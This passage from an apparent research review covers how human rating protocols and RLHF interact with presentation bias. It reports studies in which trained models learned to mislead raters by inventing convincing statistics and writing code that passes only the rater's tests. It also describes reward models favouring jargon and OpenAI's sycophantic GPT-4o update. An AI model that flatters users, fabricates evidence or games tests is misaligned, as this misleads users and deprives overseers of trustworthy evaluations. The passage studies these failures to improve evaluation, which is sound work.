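The most likely reason is that the crowd workers weren't checking the facts. Going by their ratings in the overall format, a long correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time. Those errors included "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, and advice to relieve stress with ten cups of coffee a day. Asking people separately about accuracy doesn't help if they have only an impression to report. Wu and Aji's form had no anchors or reference material, so their result is evidence against separate scoring on its own, but little evidence about a protocol that makes raters look things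 up.

The evidence is weak even on that point. Wu and Aji describe the separate scales as a change to the rating form, not as a randomised comparison, so the workers in the two formats may have differed. The experts judged only 200 pairs in the overall format, too few for small differences to be reliable.

### Expertise and structure in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have used structured ratings for longer. Their main method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has raters highlight each error in a translation, put it in a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and mark it as major or minor. A fixed rule turns the marks into a score. Under the rule in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a major error usually counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1.

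Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to translations from WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems. The resulting ranking was very different from the competition's. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of the nine they rated, while the translators using MQM ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

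The raters changed along with the method, so any improvement could come from either their expertise or the error marking. Professional translators can read the Chinese original and tell a free translation from a wrong one, whereas the crowd workers had compared each translation with an English reference translation.

Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings on a plain scale from 0 to 6 from both crowd workers and a separate group of professionals, which helps to separate the two. The human translation that had come last ranked as follows among the ten:

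| Raters | Scale from 0 to 6 | Marking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 7th | Not tried |
| Professional translators | 2nd | 2nd |

Most of the change appeared when professionals did the rating, even when they didn't mark errors. The two professional methods produced similar rankings of whole systems, so expertise probably mattered more than structure for those rankings. The methods agreed less about individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means they would put two passages in the same order about three quarters of the time. Structure could therefore matter more for judging a single answer than for ranking systems.

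We can't tell from these data which professional method was right about those passages, because Freitag and colleagues used MQM as the standard. The field has largely done the same since. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and a simpler variant, Error Span Annotation (ESA), as the de facto gold standards in WMT. ESA drops the error categories. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), its designers claim that this lets non-experts use it. Testing that claim against known errors would fill the empty cell in the table.

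*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings still differ between protocols. It also reports that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, so the 2021 result is out of date as a judgment of machine translation. The paper's own protocol sorted the systems into seven distinguishable groups, compared with six under ESA. Finer distinctions are useful only if they are correct, and a protocol that led raters to favor longer outputs very consistently could also separate systems well.

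### Other comparisons of rating methods

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, controlled for expertise by having the same professional translators use three methods: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two translations.

Marking errors side by side made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators marked the same words in both translations 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Agreement between translators (Krippendorff's alpha) also rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. But Song and colleagues had no gold labels, so they couldn't tell whether the translators were right more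 often.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues randomly assigned 20 participants at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to one of four methods for judging eight texts by four AI models. Five participants scored each text on a five-point scale, five answered yes-or-no questions, five compared texts in pairs, and five picked the best and worst of four. All 20 also gave spoken and written feedback, bringing the total to six methods.

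GPT-4 came first under every scoring method, while the order of the other models varied. With five people per method, some of that variation could be chance. Popp and colleagues conclude that all four scoring methods were valid, because the ratings correlated with how similar each text was to a reference answer. That test is too easy to pass, because they had used the same similarity measure to pick the worst text from each model, so the eight texts already differed on it. Similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a sentence that gives the wrong age for honey can be nearly identical to one that gives the right age.

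The interviews may be the more useful part. Nearly half the participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", and some had to ask questions before they could do the task. An inexpensive pilot with a supervisor in the room could reveal a bad criterion before a developer pays for thousands of ratings.

Ratings can be much less accurate when the criteria are poor. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better answer in 100 pairs, using checklists written by people and checklists generated by Google's Gemini. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human checklists and 61% with Gemini's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study didn't test them without a checklist, so it can't show that the human checklists helped. But it does show that results depend on which criteria a structured protocol uses, so a trial of a poor protocol could wrongly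 discourage developers from using structured protocols at all.

### The missing test

To find out whether structure protects ratings from presentation effects, an experiment needs to assign raters to protocols at random, know which answers are wrong, and vary the presentation:

| Comparison | How raters got their method | Known right and wrong answers? | Presentation varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Random assignment not described | Yes | Length, spelling and grammar |
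| Freitag and colleagues | Separate groups | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | Same raters used all three | No | No |
| Popp and colleagues | At random | No, only a reference answer | No |
| *RubricBench* | Same raters used both | Yes | No |

A search for 2025 and 2026 experiments found none with people that does all three.

The closest design uses AI models as judges. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. They also varied whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it was about. A developer could run much the same experiment with human raters and two rating protocols.

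### Setting up the test

The developer starts by writing four versions of each answer:

| | Plain | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Honey is unsafe for babies under one." | "Honey is definitely unsafe for babies under one." |
| Wrong | "Honey is safe for babies who eat solid food." | "Honey is definitely safe for babies who eat solid food." |

Real answers would be longer, but their assertive versions must not add claims either. "Doctors agree that honey is safe" would be a second factual error, and a rater who caught it would be responding to substance rather than presentation.

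Experts who can't see the intended labels should confirm that the wrong answers are wrong, the correct ones are correct, and the wording hasn't changed the claims. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) used a similar blind check, in which people judged whether answers with planted factual errors matched their intended level of accuracy. Some of the errors should also come from real model outputs. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw, and it warns that its results are optimistic because real proposals can have several weaknesses.

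Each rater should see only one version of a given answer. Someone who saw both honey answers would know that one of them was wrong, and someone who saw both wordings might guess the purpose of the experiment. The developer can rotate the versions so that a quarter of each group sees each one.

The developer then randomly assigns each rater to one of the two protocols, so that no one uses both, because a person who has trained on an anchored accuracy scale can't forget it before giving an overall score. One group gives a single overall score. The other follows the structured protocol, which has a guideline to consult, an anchored scale for accuracy and a field for the supporting sentence. Both groups finish by answering the same question about whether they would accept the answer. Without this shared question, the developer would have to decide whether a 4 for overall quality is equivalent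 to a 4 for accuracy, and that choice could determine the result.

This comparison has the same problem as the translation research, because the structured group gets a guideline and more time as well as a better form. If that group does better, the developer won't know which of these helped. Adding a third group that gives an overall score, with the same guideline and the same time, would help to find out. If the third group did as well as the structured group, the anchors would be unnecessary.

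Half the answers in this design are wrong, which is probably a much higher share than raters see at work. They may become more suspicious as they notice this. Adding correct answers would make the task more realistic, but raters would have more answers to rate. The raters should also get the right answers at the end, since some of them will be parents.

### Why agreement is the wrong outcome

Agreement can be measured without gold labels, but raters may agree because they share a bias. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the two judges that agreed most were GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For crowd workers and experts, kappa was only 0.08. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed partly because they both favored long answers with several minor errors over short correct ones.

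As with averaged scores, agreement can fall when raters improve. Suppose 90% of raters accept each wrong answer, and they judge independently. Any two raters will give the same verdict 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If a better protocol cuts acceptance to 42%, two raters will agree only 51% of the time, although they make less than half as many mistakes. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers that used human ratings of long AI-written texts. Mei, Hsu and colleagues also decline to treat agreement alone as evidence of quality, and they note that low agreement can come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion.

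The main outcome should instead be how often raters accept wrong answers, and how much that changes with the wording.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the experiment produced these results for wrong answers. The numbers are invented:

| Protocol | Plain answers accepted | Assertive answers accepted | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
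| Structured | 35% | 42% | 7 points |

Structure reduces the presentation effect by 8 points. To find out how many judgements it takes to detect that, the developer chooses two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These give multipliers of 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of judgements in each of the four cells is:

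n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of p(1 − p) ÷ (change in the effect)²

Here p is the share accepted in each cell, and the four values of p(1 − p) are 0.24 + 0.2475 + 0.2275 + 0.2436 = 0.9586. With the multipliers unrounded, n is 7.849 × 0.9586 ÷ 0.08², or about 1,176 independent judgements per cell. The four cells need 4,704 judgements, and the same number for correct answers brings the total to 9,408.

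The number is large because the 8 points are a difference between two differences, and chance affects all four percentages. Comparing only the assertive wrong answers, 55% against 42%, would take about 230 judgements per cell. But that comparison wouldn't show whether structure made raters less sensitive to tone or just better at spotting errors in general.

A change of eight points may also be optimistic, since it would require structure to remove more than half of the presentation effect. If structure removed only 30%, roughly the reduction found in the more favourable interview research, the change would be 4.5 points and the test would need about 3,700 judgements per cell.

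Few researchers plan experiments this large. None of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a power calculation to choose a sample size, and the median paper had people rate 170 samples. Even with 170 judgements in every cell, an experiment would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the 8-point change, so a null result would be almost no evidence about whether structure works.

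The cost is still modest for a large developer. At five minutes per judgement and £13 an hour, 9,408 judgements would cost about £10,000, a tiny fraction of what Mercor says it pays its contractors each day.

### Repeated raters and repeated answers

The calculation assumes that judgements are independent, but in practice each rater judges many answers and many raters judge each answer.

If each rater sees both plain and assertive answers, general leniency mostly cancels out, because a lenient rater accepts more of both. Raters still differ in how much assertive wording sways them. If each rater judged ten wrong answers in plain wording and ten in assertive wording, and the assertive wording swayed everyone equally, the test would need 118 raters per protocol, which gives the same 1,180 or so judgements per cell. If the effect varied between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points,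 the test would need about 173 raters per protocol.

Having each rater judge more answers is a poor substitute for recruiting more raters. If each rater judged 50 plain and 50 assertive wrong answers, the test would need only about 79 raters per protocol, roughly half as many, but the developer would pay for more than twice as many judgements (3,950 per cell instead of 1,730).

The same problem arises with answers. If all the judgements concerned ten questions about babies, the result might depend on something peculiar to those ten. Freitag and colleagues found that a total of 900 ratings gave more accurate rankings when they spread the ratings over more documents, with three sentences from each. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements from only 19 tasks, and they rightly treat the task, rather than the judgement, as the unit when they estimate uncertainty.

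The analysis can account for both kinds of repetition with a model such as:

log(odds of accepting a wrong answer) = baseline + a × structured + b × assertive + c × (structured and assertive) + rater + answer

The terms a and b are the effects of the protocol and the wording. The experiment is designed to estimate c, which is negative if structure weakens the effect of assertive wording. The last two terms account for lenient raters and for errors that are hard to spot. The model should also let the effect of wording vary across raters and answers, or the result will look more certain than it is. The developer can run a pilot to estimate how much these effects vary, then simulate the full experiment to choose the number of raters and answers.

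### Checking for harsher raters

A protocol could reduce the number of wrong answers that raters accept just by making them reject more answers overall, including correct ones. For example, raters who must fill in an evidence field may reject an answer when they can't quickly find a sentence that supports it. Comparing how often raters reject the experiment's correct answers with and without the protocol would show whether this happens.

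Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people tell right from wrong from how willing they are to say yes. The first quantity is called d′ ("d-prime"). To calculate it, the developer converts the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted into positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose that raters who give an overall score accept 80% of plain correct answers. The fall from 40% to 35% in plain wrong answers accepted could then mean two quite different things:

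| Result | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 40% | 80% | 1.09 |
| Structured, with better judgement | 35% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Structured, but only harsher | 35% | 76% | 1.09 |

In the last row, raters are no better at recognising errors, and they reject one more correct answer for every 25 they see. That may be acceptable in a safety check, but a developer could have got the same result by telling raters to be stricter.

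Chen and colleagues found that this can happen on a much larger scale. Their AI judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, however thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked. But as the claims became more elaborate, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Counting only the errors it caught would have made it look nearly perfect. The two most advanced models barely changed, and people may react differently from the AI judges, but the experiment is a good reason to include correct answers.

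Harshness can also make the presentation effect look smaller than it is. Under the overall score, assertive wording raises acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 55%. If raters became so strict that they accepted only 5% of plain wrong answers, the same shift on the bell curve would raise acceptance to about 10%. The presentation effect would fall from 15 percentage points to 5, even though tone swayed the raters as much as before. The developer should therefore compare the effects on the bell-curve or log-odds scale as well as in percentage points. In the main example the reduction passes this test, because uniformly harsher raters would have accepted about 50% of the assertive wrong answers, not 42%.

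A structured protocol can also make ratings more valid without reducing the presentation effect. It might lower acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% when they are plain and from 55% to 45% when they are assertive, without lowering acceptance of correct ones. The presentation effect would still be 15 points, so the protocol would have failed to protect ratings against tone. But it would have stopped raters from accepting a tenth of all wrong answers, so a developer who wants to keep bad advice about honey from reaching parents should use it.

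## What happens when models are trained on the ratings

A presentation effect in an evaluation gives one model a wrong score. If a developer trains a model on the ratings, the effect also changes how that model writes, and a small preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that make the same claims and choose the more confident one 55% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score confident answers slightly higher. The difference in score is log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20, under the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use for both reward models and arena rankings.

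The developer then trains the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. If training reaches the best balance between the two, and the answers differ in nothing but confidence:

new odds of a confident answer = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ strength of the penalty)

Say the model sounded confident in 20% of its answers before training, which is odds of 0.25. A penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^2, or about 7.4, and the model now sounds confident in 65% of its answers. The table gives the result for other preferences and for a weaker penalty:

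| Raters choose the confident version | Confident answers after training, penalty 0.1 | Confident answers after training, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 65% | 93% |
| 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real training is messier, but the direction is right.

Training on ratings also reinforces correct answers, because raters prefer them, but this doesn't necessarily offset the effect of their preference for a confident style. A model can always add "definitely" to an answer, but it can give the right age for babies to start eating honey only if it has learned it. When it doesn't know the answer, it can improve its rating only through style. Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive.

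### Approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main early experiment on real raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote short programs.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how raters worked. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in their collection.

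People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Each task had 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
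| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a better model each time.

The raters had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the task-specific reward, their mistakes rose by 15.6 points and their approval by 6.0. Accepting more wrong answers raises both figures, while rejecting more correct ones raises mistakes and lowers approval. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, wrong answers accepted rose by 10.8 points as a share of all answers, and correct answers accepted fell by 4.8. The raters weren't putting in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task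 both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. After training, they were consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case the model invented economic statistics, which the rater then gave as the reason for agreeing. Invented statistics change an argument's substance as well as its presentation, so the experiment measures how training exploits raters' weaknesses in general, not just their weakness for style.

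The size of the effect is uncertain. To calculate how often raters accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues used only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per comparison. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the 24-point rise is about 13 points. Raters also had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read, so they could only search for the relevant part. With an hour, they might have accepted fewer wrong answers, though many paid raters get no more than three minutes.

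A more serious objection to the reading results is that the models may not have seen the passage. The paper lists the question and the two options, but not the passage, as inputs for training both the reading model and the task-specific reward model. An average passage would also have been too long for Llama 2, the model used in the experiment. If neither model saw the text, the reward model couldn't check an argument against it, and training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. The set-up would then partly explain why correctness stayed flat. This is uncertain, because the paper also describes some arguments as quoting real fragments of the passage. The objection doesn't apply to programming, where the model saw the whole problem and raters were misled in the same way, but the reward there only imitated human ratings. The experiment is good evidence that training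 can make errors harder to catch, but weak evidence of how much this happens in today's much larger models.

### Reward models can favour what raters dislike

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models often don't copy raters' preferences faithfully. They had a language model rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each of the five features, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair and the majority deciding. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

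People chose the padded answer 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose vague answers far more often than people did, although the human judges in that comparison were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about. The reward models chose list formatting and flattery about as often as people did, or less often. But commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

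A reward model can learn to give high scores to padding that people reject, because it is trained on natural answers, in which features occur together. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was also better informed. A reward model trained on those choices can't separate the effect of the jargon from the effect of the information. A developer could therefore collect valid accuracy ratings and still get a reward model that scores jargon highly, if the accurate answers happened to contain more of it.

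Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from lower disagreement on vagueness (down about 23 points) and jargon (down 17). Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, though with 100 pairs per feature those increases could be due to chance. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

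The correction is blunt because it trains the reward model to prefer answers without a feature, even where people like that feature. It's better suited to padding than to lists, which can help a reader. The researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would reach users. To improve factual accuracy, a developer could instead add training pairs like answers A and B, where the polished answer is wrong and the clumsy one is right.

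### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier company statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the clicks, so its account of how much they contributed is its own early estimate.

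OpenAI's checks before launch also failed to catch the sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But one measure in those user trials was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal the company had just added to training, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up would pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

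### Candidates who know how they will be scored

Structured ratings should weaken the first step of this process. If fact-checking and anchored scales cut raters' preference for confident wording from 55% to 52%, the model in the table above would end up sounding confident in 36% of its answers instead of 65%, though that is still nearly twice the 20% it started with. Structure also brings a new risk, because the model can learn to satisfy a fixed set of criteria without giving better answers.

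Interviewers have the same worry about candidates who learn the criteria. In *Transparency in Structured Interviews*, Klehe, König and colleagues (2008) ran practice interviews for job seekers, mostly students and recent graduates. In the larger of two studies, some of the 269 participants heard before each question which quality it was meant to assess. They scored about 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. Yet the interview predicted performance in simulated work tasks about equally well for both groups, with average correlations of .22 for those who knew the criteria and .24 for the others.

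The higher scores may partly reflect who was in each group. Klehe and colleagues assigned people by availability, and the informed group had also done somewhat better on the work tasks, which came before the interview. The result for prediction is reassuring, but it comes from a group in which everyone knew the criteria. If only some candidates know them, those candidates can rank higher because of inside knowledge. Melchers, Kleinmann and colleagues found that candidates did better on questions whose criterion they had worked out for themselves. An AI developer faces this problem whenever it compares a model trained on its rating scale with one that wasn't.

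Coaching can be harmless or even useful if it teaches candidates to give relevant answers. Levashina and colleagues cite research by Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008) in which an interview became more reliable and predicted performance better when candidates knew what it assessed. Training a model on a good accuracy scale could work the same way, if the easiest way to score well is to be accurate.

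Leaked questions seem to matter less than leaked criteria. *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* (Reiter, Salvatori and colleagues, 2006) studied interviews in which applicants to health courses move through a series of short stations. In one trial, a random half of 57 applicants saw the prompts two weeks early. In another, each half of 384 applicants saw one of two prompts early. In a third, 38 people sat the same seven stations twice in a day. Scores did not differ significantly in any of the trials. *Multiple Mini-Interviews in the Age of the Internet* also found no sign that reusing questions made them easier.

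This offers AI developers little reassurance, because an applicant who sees a question early never sees the score, while a model in training receives a score for every attempt.

Follow-up questions can also reveal what the questioner is looking for. Interviewers use them to test doubtful claims, but Levashina and colleagues report an experiment in which follow-ups increased faking, apparently because candidates took them as hints about which answers mattered. Until there is better evidence, they recommend planned, neutral follow-ups that are the same for everyone. In a rated conversation, the rater could ask "What is your source?" instead of "Are you sure honey is safe?", which hints at the answer. The rater then has to open the source, since a model can invent one.

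### Training on written criteria

Instead of training on overall preferences, a developer can use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or an AI judge scores one by one. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used something close to a rubric whose only items were the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass them without writing correct programs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test, so the rater could tell it was wrong. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own few tests.

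When the researchers used a fuller rubric that rewarded programs only for passing every test, an average of 34 per problem, correctness rose and raters were misled far less often. For reading, they rewarded only the right choice of answer. Correctness rose again, but the arguments stayed unconvincing and often left raters unsure, because the reward didn't depend on the quality of the explanation. Training improves what the rubric scores, so a developer who wants clear explanations has to score them separately.

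A model trained only on the accuracy scale for parents' questions could learn to claim very little, since that is an easy way to avoid false claims. Training on the completeness scale as well prevents this. Other gaps in the scales will show up only once a model has exploited them, so somebody has to read high-scoring answers during training.

An AI judge makes rubrics affordable but adds mistakes of its own. Even a judge that agrees closely with gold labels in an evaluation, like the one in *Beyond Binary Labels*, may do worse in training, because the model being trained can drift towards the kinds of answer the judge gets wrong.

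### Keeping some ratings out of training

A developer needs at least one set of ratings that it never uses for training, with new questions and gold labels to check the ratings against. If approval in the training data keeps rising while accuracy in the separate set stays flat, the model is probably learning to please raters.

The separate set becomes less reliable with use. A developer who trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the set has begun to select for its mistakes, even though no version was trained on it. Developers can slow this by adding new questions and limiting how often anyone consults the set.

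The validity test also needs repeating for each new model, using errors that model made and not only planted ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the team's own RLHF model, which had learned to write misleading programs without anyone intending it. Raters who have learned to spot planted errors could fail in the same way.

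Suppose raters accept 41% of the old model's wrong answers, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51% in the new model. The developer then needs about 390 independent judgements of wrong answers from each model, by the same kind of calculation as for the validity test.

A rise could mean that the new model is more persuasive, or that it makes fewer obvious mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to spot however it words them. Comparing the models on questions that both got wrong helps, but the errors can still differ in subtlety. To separate the two explanations, the developer can have some raters judge the new model's wrong answers as written and others judge them with the confident wording and praise removed. If raters catch many more errors in the plain versions, the style is making errors harder to spot, and the developer should fix the ratings before training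 on them again.
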